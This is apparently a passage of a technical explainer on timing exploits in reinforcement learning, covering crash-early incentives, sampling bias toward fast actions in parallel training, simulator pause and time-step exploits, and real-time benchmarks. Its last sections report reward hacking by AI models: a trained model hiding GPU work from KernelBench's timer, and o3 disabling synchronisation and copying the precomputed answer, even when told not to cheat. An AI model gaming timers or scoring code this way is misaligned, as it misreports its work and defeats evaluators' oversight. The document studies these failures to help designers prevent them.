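The danger is greater in practice than in the example, because a model in training mostly writes scripts that are worse than the best one. Even at the true best rate of 0.08, a script that scores 0.6 in 10 seconds has a relative reward of −0.2, which is lower than that of an immediate crash. The model might therefore learn to crash before it learns to write better scripts.

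The safe price for comparing single attempts is the current policy's own rate. If a policy earns N points in D seconds on average, a small change to it changes the rate N/D by approximately

(ΔN − ρΔD)/D, with ρ = N/D

For a model that always scores 0.6 in 10 seconds, this rate is 0.06 per second. Its honest scripts then have a relative reward of 0 and its crashes have −0.006, so training correctly favours the honest scripts. Tian and Yang decided against using this rate because measuring it would take many slow runs after every update. They instead estimate the rate of the best choices, and taking the 95th percentile raises the estimate even further, so they needed a separate defence against crashes.

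They treated every failed script as if it had run for the full time limit and subtracted another 10 points. With a limit of 600 seconds and a deduction of 0.1 points per second, a failure scores −70 however quickly it happens. A valid script scores at least 0 before the deduction and loses at most 60 points, so its total never falls below −60. The 10-point penalty would not have been enough alone, because a script that crashed after 0.1 seconds would have ended with −10.01, while a valid script that scored 0.9 in 200 seconds would have ended with −19.1.

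The remedy works with any positive penalty per unit of time, but it makes the penalty for failure extremely large compared with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can write a safe script that scores 0.5 in 10 seconds or a more ambitious one that scores 0.8 in the same time. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of time, the ambitious script is worth writing only if its chance of failing is below about 0.4%. The agent also has no reason to make a faulty script stop early, since a crash in the first second brings the same penalty as one in the last.

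### Quick tasks and hard tasks

Even when time is valued correctly, an agent can earn more reward by failing quickly if each failure brings a new task. Suppose easy and hard tasks arrive in random order and are equally common. Each is worth 0.8 points, but an easy task takes 10 seconds and a hard one takes 40. An agent that does every task earns 1.6 points every 50 seconds on average, or 0.032 points per second. An agent that crashes on the hard tasks after 0.1 seconds earns 0.8 points every 10.1 seconds on average, or 0.079 points per second.

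An agent is right to skip hard tasks if the supply of tasks is unlimited and nobody needs the hard ones in particular. Animals do the same when they pass over a poor patch of food. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* explains the standard rule, the marginal value theorem, which says that an animal should take an opportunity if its rate of reward is higher than the average rate of the alternatives, including the time it takes to reach them. In most studies, animals and people stay with an available reward for longer than they should under this rule.

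An agent that can't skip a hard task may still be right to hurry through it. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, tested how well people do this. Participants watched a canoe move back and forth on a screen and judged which of two flags it would eventually reach. They became more accurate the longer they watched, but each of the 40 blocks lasted only one minute. Easy and hard trials were equally likely, and a symbol showed which kind came next. A right answer won 20 coins in an easy trial and 1 coin in a hard one, and a wrong answer lost the same amount.

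The researchers modelled the task as an SMDP and subtracted a penalty for the time each trial took, as relative reward does. Because the total time was fixed, the participants with the highest reward rate would collect the most coins. The best strategy was to answer hard trials after seeing much less evidence than on easy ones. Suppose a participant earns one coin per second overall. On a hard trial, a guess is worth 0 coins on average and an answer they are certain of is worth 1, so watching for more than one extra second loses more coins than it can gain. Even so, several participants never learned to hurry.

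In a second experiment, no symbol indicated the difficulty. The best strategy was to require less evidence the longer a trial lasted, because a long trial was probably a hard one. The participants instead seem to have judged the difficulty first and then decided how much evidence to wait for.

Hurrying was legitimate here because the hard trials had no value beyond their coins. It becomes an exploit when somebody needs the hard tasks done. *Task Selection and Workload* proposes that people turn to easier tasks as their workload grows, and finds that this hurts performance.

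Suppose a software agent answers customers' requests for help. An easy request takes 1 minute and earns 1 point, and a hard one takes 10 minutes and earns 3 points. Eight hard requests arrive each day, along with more easy ones than the agent can handle. In a working day of 480 minutes, the agent earns 424 points if it answers all the hard requests and 480 if it answers only easy ones. Its score is the points it earns divided by the time it spends working, so the score leaves out the time that customers with hard requests spend waiting.

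One remedy is to give more than 10 points for a hard request, so that the agent earns more per minute on hard requests than on easy ones. Another is to deduct points for every minute that a request stays open. Even a tiny penalty is enough in the long run, because neglected requests pile up. After 100 days the agent has 800 of them, and at 0.001 points per minute each it loses 384 points a day, far more than the 56 points it gains by ignoring hard requests. The penalty works only if a request stays open until somebody solves it. If a failed attempt also closes the request, the agent can avoid the penalty by failing quickly.

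## How parallel training favours fast actions

An agent can come to favour fast actions because of the way training systems collect results, even if its score doesn't depend on time. To save time, many copies of the agent, called workers, act in parallel, while a program called the learner updates the policy with whatever results have come back. If quick actions are overrepresented among those results, the policy can drift towards them. The agent then hurries as if speed raised its score, but this is not a timing exploit, because the agent ends up with a lower score than it could have had.

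### A classifier that ran in under a second

Yang and colleagues saw a preference for fast actions emerge when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on data-science competitions. One competition asks for a program that predicts which written requests for a free pizza succeeded. During training, the programs' average running time fell sharply. The model settled on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. After the researchers changed the training method, the model wrote a program that took 115 seconds but scored higher, at 0.66.

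The learner used a policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action's result is than the policy's average, so better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less likely.

According to Yang and colleagues, the number of results that the learner receives for an action in a period of length T is approximately

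n(a) ≈ π(a|s) · T / δ(a)

where δ(a) is the action's duration. An action that takes half as long would then get twice as many updates. To cancel this, they multiply each update by the duration:

∇J = E[ δ · ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

In practice they also divide δ by the average duration in the batch, the set of results used for one update, to avoid very large steps.

In a constructed example, an agent picks a fast action and a slow action with probability 10% each, and its other actions are worse than both. Because the two actions are equally likely, ∇log π has the same size for both, so the total update towards each is proportional to its number of results times its advantage.

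| | Fast action | Slow action |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 s | 100 s |
| Advantage | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Results in 1,000 s, by the formula | 100 | 1 |
| Total push | 10 | 1 |
| Total push, weighted by duration | 10 | 100 |

Without weighting, training reinforces the fast action ten times as strongly as the slow one, although the fast action's advantage is only a tenth as large. Weighting reverses this ratio, so the slow action is reinforced ten times as strongly.

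The worse actions matter in this example because if the agent had only the fast and slow actions, the fast one would be below average, and extra results from it would make the agent less likely to choose it. Too many fast results are harmful when a fast action is better than average but not the best.

In the experiment, the model trained with the weighting found slower but better programs, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, whereas the model trained without it quickly converged on logistic regression. The average running time still tended to fall even with the weighting.

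The trained model beat much larger models that received instructions but no further training on 8 of 12 competitions, and it scored 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average. Its error in identifying leaves was 0.124, compared with Claude's 0.436, but it scored only 0.527 at matching phrases from patents, compared with Claude's 0.805. These results are weak evidence about the weighting itself, because the researchers also gave partial credit to programs that failed late and, half the time, asked the model to improve an earlier program, which alone raised scores by 8% on average. They had also picked competitions in which the untrained model could already produce a valid entry.

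### Do fast actions really finish more often?

The formula for n(a) is wrong for a worker that simply runs one action after another. Suppose a worker chooses between the 1-second action and the 100-second action with equal probability. In 10,100 seconds it completes about 100 of each. The formula predicts about 5,050 fast actions and 50 slow ones, which would be right if the worker divided its time equally between the two. But it divides its choices equally, and therefore spends 99% of its time on slow actions. The correct count is

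n(a) ≈ π(a|s) · T / δ̄

where δ̄ is the average duration over all the policy's choices. Since δ̄ is the same for every action, the learner receives results in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

Glynn and Heidelberger (1990) showed in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations* that the bias in the average of all the simulation runs one computer completes by time t shrinks faster than 1/t. A lasting preference for fast actions therefore needs another cause, one that keeps slow actions from reaching the learner once they have started.

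Timeouts can favour fast actions, as Yang and colleagues mention, and so can discarding unfinished work. The training system in *Maco-RL* (2026) discards unfinished runs each time it sends an updated policy to the workers, and most of these runs are slow ones. In *Anytime Monte Carlo*, Murray, Singh and colleagues (2016) proved a more general result for simulations that have been running for a long time. The chance that an interruption catches a given state is proportional to how often the state arises multiplied by how long it lasts on average. In the example, slow actions are half of the worker's choices but 99% of the actions that an interruption catches.

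How much this matters depends on the time between interruptions. The averages below are for the same worker if it drops its current action at each interruption and starts afresh.

| Time between interruptions | Fast actions completed | Slow actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 1 | 0 |
| 150 s | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 s | 10 | 9 |

On average, the worker completes one fast action before each slow one. It loses one slow action per interval, which has little effect if the interval is 1,000 seconds but removes every slow result if it is 50 seconds.

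Adding workers doesn't remove the bias toward fast actions. Glynn and Heidelberger showed in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* that, with a fixed time limit, the average of the completed runs generally converges to a wrong value as the number of processors grows. No other formula based on the completed runs can always correct this. If every run that exceeds the limit scored one point more, the true average would be higher, but the completed runs would be the same.

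Yang and colleagues used an algorithm that favours fast programs in a third way. It starts more programs than it needs and updates the policy as soon as the first 128 have finished. If it starts 384 programs and half of them are fast, about 192 finish after one second, so fast programs fill the batch. Weighting by duration can't correct this, because the batch contains no slow results to weight, and dividing by its average duration gives every fast program a weight of about 1. This may be why running times kept falling despite the weighting, although the model may also have learned to write more efficient programs.

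### Short runs arrive first

Even if every run eventually reaches the learner, most of the early results come from short runs. Suppose 1,000 workers start together, each choosing between the fast and the slow action as before. Within about ten seconds they return roughly 1,000 fast results and no slow ones. With batches of 128, the learner can make seven updates before the first slow result arrives. By then the policy may rarely choose the slow action.

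The company Upstage describes this start-up problem in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained for long tasks, and warns that the model could learn a false connection between response length and reward. Upstage's system therefore generates several batches' worth of runs before the first update, which gives long runs time to finish. It then sorts the waiting runs by length, divides them into bins and takes the oldest run from each, before that run becomes too outdated to use. For example, it could fill a batch of 100 from 400 waiting runs by using 100 bins of four.

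Other developers report the same problem and handle it differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes discarding some of the short runs that finish early. When its learner updates the policy, unfinished runs pause and then continue under the new version. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that taking whichever run finishes first fills early batches with short, easy tasks and leaves the hard ones for later, which makes training unstable. MiniMax therefore restricts the learner to a window of the oldest runs in the queue. With 100 runs in the queue and a window of 30, the learner may take any finished run among the 30 oldest but must leave the others until the window moves. A slow run at the front holds the window in place, so newer runs can't overtake it indefinitely.

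These methods correct the order in which results arrive, but a system can still lose long runs because they are out of date. Solar Open 2's system counts the updates since the model generated each token. It ignores tokens that are too old, and drops the whole run if too few recent ones remain. This keeps many long runs that a stricter system would discard, but not all. Suppose a token is too old after more than three updates and at least half of a run's tokens must be recent. A run spread evenly over ten versions of the policy has at most 40% recent tokens, so the system always drops it.

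Giving priority to short runs does not necessarily cause more long runs to be discarded. *VenusRL* (2026) presents a system that predicts how long each run will be and favours those most likely to complete the next batch. Over 100 updates, it discarded no more of the longest runs than two other systems did, and in a representative test all three reached nearly the same reward. Rollflash, one of those two systems, discarded more long runs because outdated runs kept competing with newer ones for computing time and made little progress.

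*RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that starts more work than it needs and keeps what finishes first. In most rounds, it starts 25% more prompts and 25% more responses to each prompt, or about 56% more responses overall. It saves the prompts that produce long responses for separate rounds, and the paper argues that this leaves the overall sample unchanged. The sample of prompts does stay the same, but in the short rounds the system also drops the slowest responses to each prompt. Because the model controls the length of its responses, this still removes some of its longer ones from training.

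### When weighting by duration overcorrects

If workers run actions in sequence and no results are lost, the learner already receives results in the right proportions. In the example with advantages of 0.1 and 1.0, it correctly reinforces the slow action ten times as strongly as the fast one. Weighting results by duration raises that ratio to 1,000.

The weighting can then favour a worse action. If a slow program has an advantage of 0.05 and takes 100 seconds, while a fast one has an advantage of 0.5 and takes one second, the weighted pushes are 5 and 0.5, so the slow program gets ten times the push. A slow program that does worse than average, though, is penalised 100 times as heavily as an equally bad fast one, which could discourage the agent from trying slow programs at all.

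A better weight is 1 divided by the share of started actions that reach the learner. With interruptions every 150 seconds, the worker starts two slow actions for each one it completes, so slow results need a weight of 2. With interruptions every 1,000 seconds, they need a weight of about 1.1. A weight of 100 would be far too large in both cases. To calculate this weight, the training system has to record which actions the workers start as well as which they finish.

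Weighting by duration is correct if each kind of action has a fixed number of workers. For example, if 50 workers do only one-minute tasks and 50 do only 100-minute tasks, the learner receives 100 short results for every long one, which matches the formula. Limiting how many tasks from each dataset may run at once can have a similar effect. DeepSeek uses such limits to control the mix of tasks in its batches, so whoever sets them has to account for how long the tasks take.

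The alternative is to decide in advance which runs will count. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, a tool for testing trained agents, assigns a fixed number of episodes to each parallel copy of the environment, so that short episodes aren't overrepresented. In training, this can mean waiting a long time for slow runs to finish. Yang and colleagues decided against waiting for every program because some could take days. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes letting slow runs continue through several policy updates, which avoids the wait without losing those runs. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) similarly store completed episodes in a queue until the learner uses them.

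### Whether time has a price

Correcting the sample removes an unintended preference for speed. Tian and Yang deliberately added such a preference by training on the reward rate in competitions from the same benchmark. Which approach is right depends on whether the reference objective penalises time spent.

In the pizza competition, the slow program scored 0.02 points more than the fast one and took about 114 seconds longer. The slow program is the better choice if a second of computing is worth less than about 0.00018 points. This is likely to be true for somebody who needs one good entry, but not for a designer who wants as many points per second as possible from repeated attempts.

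The penalty for taking longer can also vary from one user to another. DeepSeek trained its model with a penalty on reasoning length that shrinks as the requested effort rises, so a user who needs a quick answer can choose a lower effort. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens overall.

A designer who includes time in the reward still has to correct the sample for missing slow runs. MiniMax uses a window to protect slow runs and a separate reward to favour finishing quickly. Without the correction, fast actions would benefit from both the reward and the skewed sample. If a fast and a slow action have the same advantage after the time penalty, but half of the slow results never reach the learner, the fast action still has twice the effect on the update.

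## Simulators that change their time step, pause or wait for the agent

Penalizing an agent for clock time works only if the clock runs independently of the agent. In a simulation, the program controls the clock, and agents can gain from how it does so. The program sets how much simulated time passes in each step, may offer a command that pauses the game, and usually stops the clock while the agent computes.

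### Bodies that lengthened the time step

A physics simulator computes where everything is at one moment, then jumps ahead by a short interval, called the time step, and computes it again. Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computation.

Lehman and colleagues describe a soft-robot simulator that adjusted its time step to each robot's body. It treated robots made of more cells as less stable, so it used shorter steps for them. Over many generations of simulated evolution, the robots shrank to a few cells, which gave them a long time step. A robot's bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards. The push gave the robot energy that it had not produced itself, which made it vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

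If one cell of a simulated robot falls at 1 metre per second, it can sink at most 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of 0.001 seconds, but up to 10 millimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the force that pushes it back out works like a spring, the stored energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can give the robot up to 100 times as much energy.

To fix the problem, the researchers increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less. With more damping, the robots gained less from the exploit, and the other two changes reduced their influence over the time step.

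The error was in the simulated movement, so changing how the score treats time would not have helped. Rerunning the finished design with a short, fixed time step is a more useful check. A robot that really walks should travel about as far as before, but one that depends on simulation errors should slow down.

Karl Sims's swimming creatures also gained energy from errors in how the simulator calculated each time step, though nothing in the account suggests that they changed the step's length. His simulator first used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when something moved fast. Some creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

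A weight on a spring shows how this can happen. Without friction, its energy should stay constant, but the simplest Euler method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the time step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy each second. A weight that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

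### Pausing before a loss

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presented a program that plays Nintendo games using search rather than reinforcement learning. From a short recording of a person playing, the program finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the level. It then tries button presses in a copy of the game and picks those that increase these numbers.

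In Tetris, the player has to fit falling pieces into complete lines. The program completed none, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. In the game Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it tried out random plans. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that the program counted a paused game as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

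Whether pausing in Tetris is an exploit depends on how the game is scored. Suppose a player has earned 1,000 points in 100 seconds and the next piece will end the game. The player can lose now or pause until the designer switches off the machine 100 seconds later.

| Score | Lose now | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Points per game, minus 500 for losing | 500 | 1,000 |
| One point per frame until the game ends | 6,000 | 12,000 |
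| Points per second by an outside clock | 10 | 5 |
| Points per second by the game's own clock | 10 | 10 |

Pausing raises the first two scores without improving the agent's play, so it is a timing exploit under those scores. It lowers the third score and leaves the fourth unchanged.

The score per game has a second weakness if the designer averages only finished games. A player whose games alternately earn 1,000 and 200 points averages 600, but can raise that average to 1,000 by pausing every low-scoring game before it ends.

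A designer can remove these incentives by giving each game a time limit on an outside clock and counting any game still paused at the limit as a loss. Banning the pause button is simpler, but that button may be needed to start the game. Murphy was reluctant to ban it and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

The pause in Bubble Bobble is harder to classify as an exploit, because the program played better after pausing and human players may pause too. It is an exploit only if the designer wants to measure how well the program plays without extra time to plan.

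### Worlds that wait

Most benchmarks pause the environment while the agent computes each action. If the agent is meant for a setting that keeps changing while it computes, thinking longer can raise its benchmark score but make it perform worse in that setting.

Tang and colleagues found examples of this when they raised the reasoning effort of language models from low to high. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from completing 42% of tasks to 58% when the clock paused for it, but fell from 16% to 8% when the clock kept running. Claude Opus 5 rose from 62% to 70% under the paused clock, but fell from 44% to 30% when each token it generated used up simulated time. There were only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's fall was a difference of four tasks. The effect also varied between models, and Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36% under the token clock. The researchers set the effort themselves, so the models were not exploiting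 anything. But if a model could choose its effort and trained only under the paused clock, training would favour high effort even where it hurts performance on a running clock.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which the environment keeps running while the agent chooses an action. The agent has exactly one time step to choose, and its previous action stays in effect during that step. For example, a robot rolling at 2 metres per second with time steps of a tenth of a second moves 20 centimetres before its new command takes effect.

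To choose well, the agent has to know which action is already under way. Ramstedt and Pal therefore replace the state sₜ with the pair

xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the action the agent chose during the previous step. They proved that an agent acting in real time then behaves exactly like an agent in an ordinary, waiting environment whose states are these pairs. Standard algorithms can therefore still be used, although they may learn less well. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, did worse in the real-time versions of its tasks. It had to learn from experience that a new action has no effect until the next step. An algorithm that Ramstedt and Pal designed around this delay outperformed it.

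Fixing an agent's thinking time at one step stops it from raising its score by thinking longer, but also stops it from taking longer over a difficult decision.

### Learning on a robot that doesn't stop

A robot that learns while it works has to both choose actions and update its policy. A synchronous system does these jobs in turn, so the robot gets no new commands during an update. An asynchronous system runs them as separate processes.

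*Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a robot arm with a camera at its tip. The arm had six seconds to find a red bean bag and stay close to it. The researchers tested each approach with small and large images, running each of the four combinations 25 times for two hours per run. The asynchronous agents acted every 40 milliseconds, and the synchronous ones every 75 or 80.

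The asynchronous agents earned significantly more reward with both image sizes. The asynchronous agent with large images also beat the synchronous agent with small images, despite making fewer policy updates, so the number of updates can't explain its advantage. Faster reactions may explain it, but the asynchronous agents also took 108,000 steps in the same training time, compared with 57,600 or fewer for the synchronous ones. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of faster reactions from that of more experience.

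The comparison was fair only because Parsaee and colleagues multiplied each reward by the time between actions. The asynchronous agents made about twice as many decisions in six seconds, so without this scaling they would have scored about twice as much for holding the arm in the same place.

### Choosing how long to wait or think

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, chose how long to wait between actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how each action specified when AlphaStar would next observe the game and act. AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, so it could react late to surprises. In matches against people, there was a further delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation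 and the resulting action.

AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without a discount, so it did not depend on how many decisions the agent made. Acting quickly could still help it win. Earlier StarCraft programs had made tens of thousands of actions a minute, far more than a person can, so the researchers limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds. This cap alone would still allow a burst of 22 actions in one second, because the game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds and an agent could act at every step. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun in *We spoke to Google about their AI* that limits over longer periods also kept the average rate reasonable.

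In smaller training experiments, both lowering and raising the cap made the agent weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions may have learned precise control of individual units instead of varied strategies.

AlphaStar chose how long to wait between observations, whereas the agent in *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) chooses how long to plan. A small network decides whether a search program will plan for one, two, three or four frames, and a separate, fast network supplies an action for each frame in the meantime. This agent scored 45.6 in Tetris, compared with 27.6 for the best agent with a fixed planning time, and 2,370 in Pac-Man, compared with 2,149. The search got the same amount of computing per frame in every case, so the gain came from using it at better moments. In Pac-Man, for example, the agent reacted within one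 frame when a ghost was close and planned for longer when the ghosts were far away.

The designers didn't need a separate penalty for thinking, because the ghosts kept moving while the agent thought, but they did have to discount rewards per frame rather than per decision. Muppidi and colleagues warn that a discount per decision would favour many short periods of planning over a few long ones. For positive rewards, however, it would favour a few long periods, because fewer decisions mean less discounting.

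### Language models on a running clock

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) ran the same 100 small visual games at different speeds to measure the effect on scores. In one game, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra completed the following shares of the games:

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Highest reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
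| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

The extra reasoning added 17 percentage points when the game paused, but only one at normal speed. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, completed 9 of 20 at normal speed.

Two models can also swap ranks when a game keeps running while they respond. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

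Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since no model averaged more than 16.62. Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused or slowed games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's score to 24.19. GPT-6.1-sol had no time limit for this work, but the final score came from games that did not wait for Jev. Wen and colleagues similarly found that an agent combining a quick model with a slower planning model did better than either kind alone.

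A game that keeps running can still let the player stop the action. Aggarwal and Welleck used other AI agents to check their games for shortcuts such as a brake that halts the moving parts. A player could use that brake the way Murphy's program used the pause button. The agents also looked for motion so regular that a player could plan every action in advance.

GPT-6 Astra completed 31% of the games at normal speed when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write scripts. In the moving keyboard game, for example, its script found the keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. If the designer only wants the code entered correctly, this is not a timing exploit, because the game clock kept running and the script finished in time. If the designer wants to measure the model's own reactions, the test has to forbid such scripts, as the main version did.

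### Missing a deadline and answering late

Engineers who build real-time systems, such as a car's brake controls, distinguish between hard and soft deadlines. The system must never miss a hard deadline. An answer that comes after a soft deadline is still useful, but less so.

An agent can miss its deadline, or it can answer after the situation has changed. Tang and colleagues saw Gemini 3.8 Flash miss a deadline in Gomoku, a board game they ran with a limit of ten seconds per move. The model kept rechecking the coordinates of its first move and took 12.52 seconds. Pan and colleagues saw a model answer too late in Snake. Turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667. The snake had therefore moved one square further before it turned, and it hit a deadly obstacle.

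Lateness should be measured up to the moment the action takes effect. Pan and colleagues call this the age of the action and distinguish it from the model's response time, because the game may not apply a finished answer until its next step.

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* points out that the environment also needs a rule for what happens when no answer has arrived. Tang and colleagues substitute a command to wait if the model finishes without producing a valid action. In the games of Pan and colleagues, the last command stays in effect while the model computes the next one, so a character that was running towards an enemy keeps running.

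Suppose a robot must choose a chute for each parcel on a conveyor belt within two seconds. It earns 1 point for a right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. If it doesn't choose in time, a person sorts the parcel by hand and the robot loses 0.3 points.

| What the robot does | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses correctly in time | The parcel goes down the right chute | 1 |
| Gives no answer | A person sorts the parcel | −0.3 |
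| Answers late, and the system ignores it | A person sorts the parcel | −0.3 |
| Answers late, and the system carries it out | A person sorts the parcel, and the next one goes down the wrong chute | −1.3 |

The penalty for missing the deadline should equal the loss from the default outcome, which here is 0.3 points for having a person sort the parcel. If the penalty were zero, a robot with a 45% chance of choosing correctly would score higher by letting the time run out than by answering. Yet answering loses only 0.1 points on average, less than having a person sort the parcel. If the penalty were 10 points, the robot would guess even with a 20% chance of being right, which loses 0.6 points on average, twice the loss from sorting by hand.

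A simulation that keeps running while the agent thinks needs no separate penalty for slow decisions, as long as it scores the consequences correctly. If the simulation waits for the agent, the designer has to compare the agent's thinking time with the deadline and apply the default action when the agent misses it.

The rule for missed deadlines can change which strategy works best. In Speed Hex, a board game that Muppidi and colleagues used, each player has a limited total time to think. In the main version, a player who runs out of time continues with quick, unplanned moves. Among the players with a fixed amount of planning, the one that planned most was the strongest under this rule. In a stricter version, a player who runs out of time loses at once. The adaptive agent then averaged 0.893 out of 1 against the player that planned most, because heavy planning often used up that player's time.

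For a soft deadline, the penalty should grow as the answer loses value. Suppose a report is worth 10 points at noon and loses 2 points every hour after that. An agent that delivers it three hours late should lose 6 points. With a flat 2-point penalty for any delay, an agent that was already late would have no reason to hurry.

The penalty for never delivering also has to be large enough, and in this example it should be the full 10 points. If it were only 4 points, the agent would abandon any report it expected to finish more than two hours late, even though a report three hours late is still worth 4 points.

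## Faked running times when speed is the score

Some agents write programs and are scored on how fast those programs run, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. The programs usually run on the same computer as the timer, so an agent may be able to write one that changes what the timer records. The designer may also have picked a clock that doesn't count all of the running time.

GenProg repairs faulty software by simulated evolution. It creates many variants of a program and lets those that pass more tests produce more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that limited how much processor time each variant could use, so that none would compute forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program does no computing.

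Processor time counts only the time a processor spends working on a program, while clock time also counts waiting. A program that computes for 2 seconds and then sleeps for an hour uses 2 seconds of processor time and 3,602 seconds of clock time. A 10-second limit stops it only if the limit applies to clock time. Processor time is still useful because clock time also rises when other programs slow the program down. A designer who cares about both can set a limit on each.

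### Work that the timer missed

Most of the recent cases involve graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The main processor places work in a queue on the GPU, then carries on without waiting for the result. An accurate timer therefore has to wait for the GPU to finish, which programmers call synchronisation, before it records the end time.

KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks in which language models try to write faster GPU programs, or kernels, for calculations common in machine learning. The speedup is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with this speedup as its reward.

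KernelBench's timer recorded the start and end times on a single GPU queue. The model learned to write programs that created extra queues and ran work there, so the timer stopped before the work finished. Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold.

Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds, the same as the reference, but runs 9.5 milliseconds of the work on a second queue that the timer doesn't measure. The timer shows 0.5 milliseconds, which looks like a 20-fold speedup, but this is a pure exploit because the result is ready no sooner.

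Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt would not be enough, so they changed the timer. Its queue now waits for all the program's other queues to finish before it records the end time. KernelBench had already waited for the whole GPU to finish, but only after recording the end time. With the new timer and other safeguards, the median speedup was 1.42-fold. The mean was 3.12-fold because a few programs had much larger speedups, up to 120-fold.

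The repaired timer doesn't explain the whole fall from 18 to 3.12, because the researchers also blocked other cheats, such as shrinking the problem. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later timed 64 of the published programs again and measured a median speedup of 1.13, compared with a claimed median of 1.41. Test conditions didn't fully match, so the difference doesn't prove that the original claims were too high.

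Programs can also move work outside the timed period without using another queue. KernelBench users found programs that returned a placeholder and computed the result only when the correctness test read it, after the timer had stopped. Li, Wang and colleagues now check that the output exists in memory before they stop the timer.

Measuring more often doesn't expose programs that hide their work, because they show the same false time on every run. To remove random errors, the researchers timed each program for 30 minutes, which allowed tens of thousands of runs or more, and repeated any measured speedup above 3-fold on another GPU. They also capped how far above average a reward could count in training, which reduces the gain from a false time but also from a real breakthrough.

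### Programs that altered the timer

A program that can reach the timer's code may be able to change it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast GPU kernel. The program o3 wrote disabled synchronisation, so the timer no longer waited for the GPU. It also found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed.

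Disabling synchronisation makes the timer inaccurate. Copying the answer leaves almost nothing to compute, so even an accurate timer would show a very short time.

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30% or more. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. These rates cover all kinds of cheating, not just faked running times.

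One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the entire scoring code on RE-Bench, which made the code easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider cheating. RE-Bench may also be harder. METR also checked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. It used another model to screen the HCAST runs, but on RE-Bench it looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the affected tasks.

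METR also added instructions to the prompt for one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

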